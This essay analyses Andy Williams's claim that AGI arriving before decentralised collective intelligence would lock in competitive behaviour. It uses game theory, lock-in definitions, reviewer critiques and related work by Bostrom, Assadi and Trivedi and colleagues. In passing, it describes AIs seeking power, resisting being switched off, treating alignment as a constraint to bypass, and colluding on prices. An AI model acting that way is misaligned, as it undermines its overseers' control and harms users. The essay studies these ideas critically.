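# Would an AGI-first transition lock in competitive behaviour?

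## What the claim says and what lock-in means

The AGI-first lock-in claim is a hypothesis about the order in which two kinds of advanced intelligence arrive. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The other is decentralised collective intelligence (DCI), a network of people or AIs that solves problems jointly with no central controller. Andy E. Williams, an independent researcher, proposed the hypothesis in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (March 2025). He argued that whichever kind comes to dominate first determines how intelligence develops from then on. If DCI comes first, intelligence settles into cooperation. If AGI comes first and development passes an "AGI-first threshold", then "competitive intelligence behaviors become locked in as permanent features of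 intelligence evolution", and intelligence can no longer shift to cooperation.

Few people have discussed this directly. Apart from the paper, there are open reviews and some forum comments, so most of the evidence comes from work on separate questions: how systems get stuck, how AI models treat one another, how old rivalries ended, and whether rival AI developers can slow down together.

### Two systems, four combinations

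Williams formally defines intelligence in general, but not AGI or DCI. The paper distinguishes the two by whether they optimise the fitness of the individual system (AGI) or of the group (DCI). This differs from the usual meaning of AGI, which concerns ability and leaves motive open. *The Case for General Collective Intelligence Rather than Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Williams, gives another description of AGI, as an AI able to redesign itself and other technology on its own.

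DCI takes more explaining because nobody has built one, though ordinary collective intelligence is common. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes groups whose members combine their own knowledge with what they learn from each other. It cites evidence for a "c-factor", a general ability of groups that predicts their performance across many tasks, much as the g-factor does for individuals. Williams (2021), in *Defining a continuum from individual, to swarm, to collective intelligence*, distinguished this ordinary kind, which handles a specific range of problems, from "general collective intelligence", which could in principle handle any problem. DCI seems to descend from that idea, with more emphasis on having no centre. By that standard, Wikipedia and prediction markets don't qualify, because each does only one kind of job.

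Competitive behaviour, in this debate, means conduct that gains resources or power at others' expense, such as racing, hoarding or striking first. A cooperative structure is a stable arrangement in which agents forgo such gains because others do too. Neither term settles who is in charge. Control and conduct are separate questions, and crossing them gives four combinations:

| | Competitive | Cooperative |
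|---|---|---|
| Centralised | An empire that seizes its neighbours' land | A government that taxes everyone to build flood defences |
| Decentralised | A market of rival firms | Villagers who share a pasture by custom |

Williams treats two of the four cells as the only options: AGI-first, which is centralised and competitive, and DCI-first, which is decentralised and cooperative. This leaves out the market and the government, and because both are familiar arrangements, the omission needs an argument. In an open review of the paper, Schneider (2025) wondered whether such a confident dichotomy was valid and complained that the evidence for it was missing. In another review, Coccia (2025) pointed out that the future might mix competition and cooperation.

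The two labels also overlap. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025) argues that AGI could itself be distributed, emerging from interactions among many simple AI agents, much as a brain emerges from neurons. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an article in *Science*, treats intelligence as social and plural by nature and expects progress to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents. If such a swarm reached general ability, AGI and a decentralised network would arrive at the same time, so neither would have come first. A decentralised network also need not be cooperative, since its agents could compete by outbidding each other.

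Even today, whether the AI industry counts as centralised depends on whether one looks at individual developers or the industry as a whole. Each large developer has a chief executive and a central plan, but the industry has neither.

### Whether AGI has already come first

The claim depends mostly on a threshold that Williams gives no way to measure. The paper's model has a variable *S* for how centralised intelligence is, with two critical values. Centralisation becomes irreversible past *S_c*, and decentralisation sustains itself past *S_d*. The paper gives no unit for *S* and no number for either critical value. In the text, Williams ties the threshold sometimes to the emergence of AGI, sometimes to its "functional autonomy", and sometimes to its dominance before DCI reaches critical mass. Those events could be decades apart. Coccia asked for an account of how to measure the model's parameters,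 among other things.

If *S_c* is by definition the point of no return, the claim faces a logical difficulty as well as a practical one, because nobody can identify *S_c* until every attempt to return has failed. If cooperation recovers after AGI, a defender of the claim can always reply that the threshold had not yet been reached.

This would matter less if AGI were clearly in the future. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that it already exists. Erika Johnson of the university reports that the journal invited the piece. According to excerpts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that no "bright line"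 test exists. But people credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without examining how anyone's mind works, and the four argue that current language models qualify by that standard.

Philosophers objected at once. Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same site, replied that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence, so how a system produces its output must count as evidence. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals and pursue them, an objection that bears more closely on Williams. Chen and colleagues grant that today's models do not set independent goals, but answer that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that speaks only when asked a question can still be intelligent.

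The dispute widened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers had warned against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

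Researchers still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, largely because they mean different things by the term. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, who thinks a truly general system would learn from far less data than today's systems do. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that this did not amount to AGI, because a gifted human had guided the work for months. Hanna and Bender (2025),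 in *The Myth of AGI*, consider the term too vague to refer to any particular technology.

If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI already exists, then AGI came first, because no DCI exists. Read literally, Williams's claim would then imply that competition is already permanent, or soon will be, and that Williams's advice to delay AGI while building DCI comes too late. The claim would also become testable, since any durable new cooperation among AI systems or their developers would count against it.

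A defender can reply that dominance matters and mere arrival does not. That may well be true, but it gives up the simple idea that the order of arrival decides the outcome. A better reply is that the claim is about an AGI with goals of its own, because Williams's route to permanent competition depends on an AI's drive to gather power. A model that only waits for questions would not count. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, does include autonomy when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On this reading, though, the independence people give their AI systems matters as well as the systems' general ability.

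### What it means for competition to be locked in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary, very well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours. The paper's examples include human extinction and a future in which independent groups set off into space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The second example has no central power, so lock-in does not require a monopoly.

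For Williams's claim to meet the definition, competition must be very likely to last after AGI arrives first, and cooperation must have had a real chance before then. If competition was going to win whatever happened, AGI locks nothing in, and the order of arrival makes no difference. Critics can therefore argue either that competition would not last or that it was coming anyway.

The philosopher William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he notes that it suggests a state nobody can escape, which leaves out the central case of rulers who could change their society at any time but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability doesn't work well either. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, changing constantly within a narrow range. Or one event, such as the United States or China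 becoming the dominant power, might shape the whole future even if the regime it produced later changed beyond recognition. MacAskill considers the definition by Finnveden and his co-authors the best available, but "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reduction are vague, so lock-in amounts to a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on earlier events. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, by which he means effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. Under this definition, persistence is a matter of degree. He guesses that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century.

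Degree is what Williams's wording blurs. At one point in the paper a move from one order to the other becomes "increasingly difficult over time". At another, competition is permanent. At a third, reversal takes an outside push large enough to overcome the lock-in, an instance of hysteresis, in which a change needs a bigger push to undo than it needed to happen. These amount to three claims of different strength:

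- Competition is costly to leave.
- Competition lasts a very long time.
- Nobody can ever leave it.

Suppose that in every century there is a 1% chance of escape from a competitive order. The order then lasts 10,000 years on average, which is long enough to satisfy the middle claim, but the chance that it survives 100,000 years is less than one in 20,000. A small, steady chance of escape is therefore enough to rule out permanence. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves every century, the probability that anyone ever escapes is about 2%. So "increasingly difficult" can amount to "practically never", but only if the difficulty grows fast enough, and Williams doesn't estimate how fast it grows. The claims also need different evidence, since a single successful exit would refute the strongest claim but leave the weakest almost unaffected.

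### Two games and a basin

Two small games from game theory help show when the order of events could matter. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, here with two AI developers, A and B, who can each race or hold back. In each table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help in a single round, since A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

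The second game is the stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each hunter does best by choosing the same prey as the other. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore stable outcomes. The second is worse, and it lasts only because each hunter expects the other to hunt hare.

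Suppose hunters in a large population meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever choice has been yielding more. Hunting hare always yields 3. Hunting stag yields, on average, 4 times the share of the population that hunts stag, so it is the better choice only when that share is above three-quarters. If the share starts above three-quarters, everyone ends up hunting stag, and if it starts below, everyone ends up hunting hare. Each of these ranges is a basin of attraction, a set of starting conditions from which a system settles into the same end state. It is often pictured as a valley in hilly ground, where a ball comes to rest if it starts on that side of the ridge.

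In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better however many others hold back, so any mixture of the two strategies moves towards racing. If life after AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, competition wins whichever system comes first, which is a problem for Williams. The order of arrival can decide the outcome only if the situation is closer to a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes, and an early push settles which one the world reaches.

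But a group in a stag hunt can also switch back from hare to stag. Once everyone hunts hare, anyone who tries for stag alone goes hungry and gives up, so more than three-quarters of the group must switch together to bring the rest along. In the other direction, just over a quarter deserting the stag is enough to start the collapse. This is a simple form of hysteresis, and it makes a shift to hare-hunting hard to reverse. Raising the value of a shared stag from 4 to 6, however, lowers the share needed to switch back from three-quarters to a half. Hare-hunting would be permanent only if nobody could ever organise the switch or change the payoffs.

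## The case that an AGI-first order makes competition permanent

Williams's case is, in effect, that once AGI dominates, nobody will be able to organise a switch to cooperation or change the payoffs.

### How competition would become permanent

Williams expects firms, armed forces and governments to develop the first AGI systems, keep them proprietary and give them fixed objectives to maximise. He then relies on instrumental convergence, an idea he takes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable enough system will seek both. An AI told to cure a disease, for instance, would do better with more laboratories and would fail if somebody switched it off. Williams expects even an AGI whose goals start out in line with human interests to behave this way.

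An AGI with more computing capacity, energy and knowledge than its rivals can use them to extend its lead. Rivals build up their own strength in response, as in a military arms race, and disarmament becomes less likely. New AI systems join whichever network is already largest. A cooperative alternative that starts later has too little computing power and influence to catch up.

Williams gives three reasons why such an order would not later turn cooperative:

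- Competitive incentives reinforce themselves, because selection favours the systems that are best at gathering resources.
- Early monopolies control the infrastructure on which all later AI depends.
- Cooperation needs a supporting structure from early on, whereas competition arises by itself from scarcity.

Even here the wording stops short of permanence: self-reinforcing incentives make a later transition "unlikely", and cooperative networks "may never recover" enough leverage.

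Control of infrastructure is a reason to expect lasting centralisation, but centralisation need not bring lasting competition. A complete monopolist would have no equal to compete with, so the "intelligence monopolies" Williams predicts are hard to reconcile with the "unbounded competition" he warns of, unless several monopolists survive.

The point about support is more promising, but it doesn't show that the support has to come early. If people always have to build cooperation deliberately, they could in principle do so after AGI as well as before. To rule that out, Williams has to rely on the argument that the monopolists would have the means to prevent it.

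Most of the argument depends on power-seeking, but power-seeking alone doesn't lead to competition. An agent that wants resources will share or trade when that gets it more, as rival firms do in a joint venture. Instrumental convergence is a theory of what an AGI would want, but whether the AGI would fight for it depends on the payoffs, as in the two games.

Williams expects a DCI-first order to be just as stable, because its members would pool resources and knowledge and no single failure could bring down the network. He cites a 2018 reinforcement-learning paper by Jakob Foerster and colleagues as evidence that decentralised agents settle on cooperation. But he adds that the agents must be "structured correctly", which concedes that decentralisation alone doesn't produce cooperation.

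### Delay AGI, build DCI

If the order of arrival can't be undone, it matters more than anything people do afterwards. Most AI safety research aims at alignment, which means giving an AI goals that match human values, but Williams calls delaying AGI "existentially more important than aligning AGI after its emergence". He proposes treaties to limit AGI research under closed, proprietary models, economic penalties for firms and states that race, and shifting funding to networked systems. He also proposes that governments monitor how concentrated AI is becoming, so that they can act before the threshold.

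His reason for doubting alignment is not convincing as it stands. He argues that an AGI would want to keep its goals stable and would therefore come to treat alignment as a constraint to modify or bypass. That follows if alignment is a set of restrictions attached to some other goal. But if developers made the goals themselves good, the same drive for stability would lead the AGI to protect them. Developers may well fail at this, but the order of arrival wouldn't be the cause.

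The policy also needs a lot of cooperation to get started, since rival states and firms would have to hold back together. Williams can answer with his main argument, that they are still able to do so now and won't be later. The urgency then depends on how near the threshold is, which nobody has measured.

### Three formal models

Williams restates the argument in three models. The most general is a state equation:

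*dS/dt = f(S, λ)*

*S* is again the degree of centralisation, and *dS/dt* is the rate at which it changes. λ (lambda) stands for outside conditions such as economic incentives and regulation. The function *f* gives the rate of change for any combination of *S* and λ. Williams doesn't give a formula for *f*, but he says that at certain values of *S* the system shifts abruptly towards one of two stable states.

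A replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, describes how a population divides between cooperating and competing:

*dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)*

The share of agents that cooperate is *x*. The payoff is *P_C* for cooperating and *P_D* for competing (D for "defection"). When cooperating has the higher payoff, the last bracket is positive and *x* grows. If half the agents cooperate and the payoff for cooperating is 0.2 higher, *x* rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05 per unit of time. Change slows towards zero as *x* approaches 0 or 1, because almost all agents are already doing the same thing. The hunters who gradually switched to the more rewarding prey were following a rule of this kind. Williams concludes that if competing has the higher payoff early on, the incentive to compete becomes fixed, and cooperation can return only through outside intervention.

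The remaining model describes where newcomers go. It uses preferential attachment, the tendency of new members of a network to connect to whatever already has the most connections:

*P(newcomer joins AGI) = k_AGI / (k_AGI + k_DCI)*

Each *k* is the number of connections in one network. If the AGI network has 90 connections and the DCI network has 10, a newcomer has a 90% chance of joining the AGI network. Williams argues that beyond some size the AGI network attracts nearly everyone, and that ending its dominance may take "intelligence-scale conflict".

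### Ice, magnets and eggs

Williams argues that the change can't be reversed, comparing it to a phase transition in physics. In a phase transition, a small change in an outside condition, usually temperature, abruptly changes a material's properties. Water freezes at 0°C, and some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. He suggests that intelligence could likewise flip into an AGI-first or a DCI-first phase.

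Phase transitions are a poor model of permanence because most are reversible, though the comparison does make sudden change easier to imagine. Ice melts, steam condenses, and a superconductor regains its resistance when it warms up. Williams's examples of changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse are the Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms in extremely cold gases, and the breaking of electroweak symmetry, which separated two of nature's forces in the early universe. But a condensate disappears when the gas warms up. Standard physics also implies that electroweak symmetry would return at temperatures like those just after the Big Bang, so its breaking is reversible in principle, though impractical to reverse on a large scale.

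Some phase transitions show hysteresis. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C, but once it freezes, the ice melts only at 0°C, a higher temperature than the one at which it froze. That supports the modest version of the claim, that competition is hard to leave. In Williams's state equation, the counterpart of temperature is λ, which includes regulation and economic incentives. Governments can change both, so if the analogy were exact, a large enough change of policy after AGI could reverse the transition to competition.

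A boiled egg would be a better analogy for Williams's argument than ice, because cooling the egg doesn't make it raw again. He would then have to explain why an AGI-first order is irreversible in the same way.

He also draws on renormalisation, a method physicists use to work out how a system looks at larger and larger scales. For example, they might take a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, divide it into blocks of nine, replace each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the nine did, and repeat. Williams argues that if AGI comes first, competition will survive every such step and reappear at each higher level of intelligence.

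Some features do survive renormalisation. If 60% of the magnets point up at random, about 73% do after one round and 94% after two, so a slight majority becomes near-unanimity. But the particular arrangement of the original magnets soon vanishes. Renormalisation is famous largely for this loss of detail, which explains why materials with very different microscopic make-up can behave alike near a phase transition. Competition would have to resemble the majority rather than the arrangement, and Williams offers no calculation to show that it does. Each round also describes the same system at a coarser scale rather than at a later time, so the method doesn't directly apply to questions about what came first.

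Williams's comparison with biological evolution fits better, because early events in evolution do constrain later ones. Land vertebrates descend from four-limbed ancestors, and although snakes have lost all four limbs, no land vertebrate has six. Thomas Kuhn's history of science supports his case less, because each abrupt shift Kuhn described overthrew a scientific paradigm that had arrived first and dominated its field.

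### What reviewers objected to

Williams posted the paper in April 2025 on Qeios, a platform that publishes preprints with open reviews. Four researchers reviewed it between April and June. All of them found the topic interesting, and their main complaints were about how well the claims were supported.

Schneider thought the paper lacked evidence and that its mathematics only made it look formal. He contrasted it with his own practice of running small simulations, which he finds humbling. Williams proposes simulations, historical case studies and an analysis of research networks, but the paper reports no results from any of them, so the "findings" in its conclusion are arguments.

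Schneider's and Coccia's doubts about the dichotomy matter for the same reason. Williams's argument requires exactly two basins. If a mixed order of competition and cooperation had its own basin, a competitive world might reach it without moving all the way to DCI at once. Neither reviewer showed that a mixed order would be stable, but the burden of proof is on Williams, who claims to know the number of stable outcomes. Schneider also worries about a lock-in that the two categories leave out, in which large language models become so entrenched that other, perhaps safer, routes to AGI get no research or investment.

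Klaus Stiefel (2025), of the NeuroLinx Research Institute, thought Williams too certain that AGI or DCI would come about at all. The objection is more serious for DCI, because if nobody can build one, there is no choice of order to make, and delaying AGI only postpones the same outcome. Stiefel was also puzzled by a digression on how intelligence understands itself, and asked how it related to the main idea. In it, Williams suggests that reasoning from externally imposed axioms inclines intelligence towards AGI, while inner visualisation inclines it towards DCI, and he admits that his own paper uses the former.

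Gilbert Giacomoni (2025), of AgroParisTech, pointed out a gap in the paper's definition of intelligence. One of its three components, *T*, stands for the transformations a system applies to itself, and Williams barely develops it. Giacomoni wanted *T* to cover systems that contain a copy of their own memory, which he thought would require rethinking the phase transitions. The gap matters to the permanence claim because an AGI able to rewrite itself might also rewrite its competitive behaviour, and only an account of *T* could rule that out.

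Coccia called the theoretical framework weak and the methods unclear, and asked for explicit hypotheses and a discussion of limitations. But the reviews are brief, and none works out whether the equations imply irreversibility. Coccia even asked for the results of a simulation that the paper doesn't contain.

Williams had already been asked for testable claims on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. He replied that people who accept only specific, mathematical arguments may shut themselves off from other ways of finding the truth, and he offered to share an algorithm and case studies privately. He compared DCI to multicellular life. Single cells failed for over a billion years to produce eyes or brains, which required a new form of cooperation. The comparison fairly illustrates why DCI might be worth having, but it fits poorly with a theory of sequencing, because single-celled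 life came first and was the only life on Earth for all that time, yet cooperation between cells still evolved.

Williams (2025) developed the complaint about critics into a theory in *Epistemic Closure and the Irreversibility of Misalignment*, which appeared ten days before the first of these reviews. He argues that cognitive, institutional, social and infrastructural filters prevent the AI safety field from recognising unfamiliar proposals such as DCI. His evidence includes an AI system's analysis of how people had rejected or ignored DCI. He considers this neglect an attractor in its own right, one that may lead to irreversible misalignment.

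Fields sometimes ignore outsiders' ideas, both good and bad, so neglect alone can't show whether DCI is a good one. Williams also counts the acceptance of the closure paper as a case study in the theory's favour, which leaves it unclear what reception would count against it. The Qeios reviewers did engage with the sequencing idea, and they mostly asked for evidence.

### Training against a fixed world

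Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a more developed argument for a related worry in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. They object to how developers train AI. A model learns from a fixed body of text and then from a frozen reward model, a program that scores its answers. Developers measure its progress on fixed tests. Nothing in this process reacts to the model, but people, institutions and other AI systems react to it once it is in use.

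The paper describes a hypothetical San Francisco in 2027, where rival booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every agent has done its job.

Trivedi and colleagues show mathematically how getting better at a task can backfire. A change in an AI's behaviour affects its results in use both directly, as it would if everyone else carried on as before, and indirectly, because others adjust. Suppose a booking agent learns a trick that wins it three extra tables but provokes countermeasures that lose it five. The agent ends up two tables worse off, even though the trick looked like pure gain in training. The proof assumes that others respond strongly and that their response hurts the AI, so it shows that such backfiring can happen, but not how often it does.

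Many social situations resemble the stag hunt, and a powerful AI can move a society from a good equilibrium to a worse one by changing the payoffs. The paper measures the harm as the welfare lost in the move. If two hunters switch from stag to hare, for example, their combined payoff falls from 8 to 6. Network effects, infrastructure and habit may then lock in the worse equilibrium by making escape "costly or impossible".

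The paper's appendix suggests that "costly" is usually the better word. Real agents make mistakes and experiment, and in models that include such noise, a population eventually leaves even a stable equilibrium. The wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population, so a bad equilibrium might last a very long time. Noise also doesn't necessarily favour cooperation. Many more hunters have to switch to move the group from hare to stag than from stag to hare, so in the very long run the group would spend most of its time hunting hare, whichever it started with. If a shared stag were worth more than 6, the group would spend most of its time hunting stag.

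Trivedi and colleagues, like Williams, think that early choices can have lasting effects and that aligning each AI separately isn't enough. They also give stronger grounds for his point that cooperation needs support. Cooperation tends to evolve where partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheats. AI agents often act anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them, so these conditions often aren't met.

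But they criticise the method of training, and their argument does not depend on whether AGI or DCI arrives first. They already see the problem in today's systems, and they do not expect decentralisation to solve it, since by itself it "guarantees nothing". They recommend testing AI against opponents that adapt, designing institutions for AI agents, and keeping people skilled enough to exercise real judgement. Developers and governments could do all of this after AGI arrived, though Trivedi and colleagues warn that late corrections are hard to make.

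They also use "cooperation" differently, to mean the process through which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which may involve competition between individuals. In research they cite, AI pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents' cooperation harmed their customers, who would have been better off with more competition. Williams's contrast between harmful competition and beneficial cooperation doesn't account for such cases.

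Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons why even a very capable AI might fail to predict how everyone else reacts. A large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people change their behaviour when they know an AI is predicting it. Both points are sound, but they show only that prediction will be imperfect. People also predict one another badly, yet they often manage to cooperate. The stronger part of the case is about current training, which developers can change.

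### Which use of AI comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) is about which uses of AI will transform society first, and it describes three possible paths. AI might change fairly little until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion, so that a world much like today's has to face superintelligence. It might instead speed up the economy first, so that people learn to handle capable agents by trial and error, while wealth concentrates and many workers lose their jobs. Or it might first change how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

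This last path has much in common with DCI-first. AI would work in the background as infrastructure, and large groups might be able to deliberate and coordinate in ways they can't today. Forethought thinks it would generally be good to have such tools early, and considers a sudden intelligence explosion unusually dangerous because people would face it without them. It also thinks people may be able to influence the order, for example by investing more in some technologies than in others.

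The essay doesn't claim that a bad order would be permanent. An early change matters because it affects who holds power and what tools they have when the next change comes. AGI and collective intelligence are compatible in the essay, since more capable agents could connect to the coordination tools as those agents arrived. A few large platforms could own the tools. The tools could also mislead the people who rely on them, so Forethought wants work on how well each transformation goes as well as on when it happens.

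This gives a reason to build coordination tools early that doesn't depend on Williams's threshold. If the tools helped rival developers reach, before AGI, even one agreement that would otherwise have come too late, building them early would have been worthwhile, whether or not competition could still be reversed afterwards.

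## The case that competition persists whichever system comes first

Several writers think the long-run future resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which competition wins whichever system comes first. Where rivals grow at different rates, those that put everything into growth end up with most of the world. This does not depend on reaching an AGI threshold, because competition is normal and continues until something stops it.

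### Agents that do nothing but grow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that we should not trust evolution to go on producing things people value, even though it has produced consciousness, language and science. He describes two futures in which life keeps getting more complex but loses everything worthwhile.

"The Mindless Outsourcers" begins with uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. In its scenario, uploads copy themselves and then start outsourcing parts of their thinking. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and other modules will handle its language and eventually its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The hugely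 wealthy civilisation that remains may contain no conscious minds to enjoy its wealth.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, but their lives consist of repetitive labour. Friendship, music and play have disappeared because they no longer help anyone to multiply.

Bostrom calls agents who keep up such pursuits "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing. They lose ground because they spend wealth that their competitors reinvest. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year on what they own. Hobbyists hold 99% of the world's wealth and spend a tenth of their income on music and conversation, so their wealth grows by 9% a year. Strivers hold the other 1%, spend nothing and grow their wealth by 10%. After about 500 years the two groups own equal amounts, and after another 500 the hobbyists own 1%. The replicator equation in Williams's paper gives the same result whenever one strategy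 always has the higher payoff, and a large head start for the other strategy only delays it.

The hobbyists in this example are far richer in absolute terms than when they began. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat, a shrinking share, from extinction, but considers both disastrous because the strivers use up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the hobbyists could protect their property indefinitely from much stronger neighbours.

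People in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, but Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Human desires evolved under other conditions and haven't adapted to current ones. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, since a newborn takes about 15 years to mature. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and double their numbers in days. No economy could grow that fast, so unless somebody limited copying, average income would fall towards subsistence and leave little to spare for activities such as music.

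One objection is that apparently useless behaviour is often beneficial. A peacock's tail signals its health, and wit or artistic skill may do the same for people. Bostrom replies that advanced beings could hire auditors to inspect them directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. This is plausible, but nobody knows what such beings would find useful, and Bostrom doesn't claim to. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads to these futures by default.

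Bostrom concludes more firmly that if growth-only agents really are fitter, partial measures won't stop them. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but learning and new combinations of modules would still produce such agents, and some people alive today would happily become one. A single country that taxed drudgery and subsidised music would be less productive than countries that didn't, and selection would resume between countries. He therefore thinks the only remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top.

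### Futures nobody chose

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI, makes a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on uploads or joyless workers. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The difference from the course that the dominant actors would have picked beforehand, if they could, has to be large and lasting.

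A future can include competition without being evolutionary, since firms can compete for customers under rules that a society adopted on purpose. A compromise doesn't count as evolutionary either, even if it leaves everyone half satisfied. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad, since people might end up with a good world that nobody planned.

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming gets more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than the foragers they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it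 wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision and Stone Age people had no means of making it together.

Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Even if it is right, it shows only that competition can transform human life without anyone's consent. It doesn't show that the result is permanent, because the Industrial Revolution later transformed farming societies. Assadi suggests two ways the effects of competition might last much longer.

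One way a set of practices could become locked in is for technology to stop changing. New inventions keep altering which practices are advantageous, and as long as they do, no set of practices stays dominant permanently. If invention eventually runs out, whatever works best at that point could remain dominant indefinitely, as a stable equilibrium.

The other is that competition changes what the competitors want. Digital minds that copy and modify themselves might evolve to focus harder, enjoy work more or fear failure more, and lose whatever doesn't help, as whales lost their hind legs. If they later end the competition and choose a future, they will choose according to values that competition has already shaped. The effects of competitive behaviour could therefore be permanent even if the behaviour itself is not, a possibility that Williams's claim doesn't account for.

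Assadi also reports evidence against this view. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. Some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi answers that people can make such choices because they live far above subsistence, which may not last if growth has limits and populations catch up. Assadi adds that rapid technological change gives selection too little time to eliminate inefficient institutions. Both answers are reasonable, but they are predictions about a distant future, while the counterexamples already exist.

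### Three things that could prevent it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future.

A world government with a monopoly of force could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that nobody wants to see spread. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have tended to grow, from bands to cities to superpowers, which might point towards a single state. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years of unity would cover only a small part of the time in which the Earth can support life.

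Rivals might restrain themselves through **strong multilateral coordination**, without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, states cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

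Such arrangements are harder to reach when the parties can't trust one another's promises. Two countries might agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could then divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might use its new territory to demand more, and if it can't commit not to do so, the weaker one may prefer to fight now. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty and jointly built robots that enforce the treaty.

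Joint engineering also has risks. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking that a country was really dismantling nuclear warheads. The software had to look innocent to expert readers while accepting fake warheads, and the winning entry did both. Some writers expect AGIs to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because a system built like today's neural networks might find its own code about as hard to read as people find their brains.

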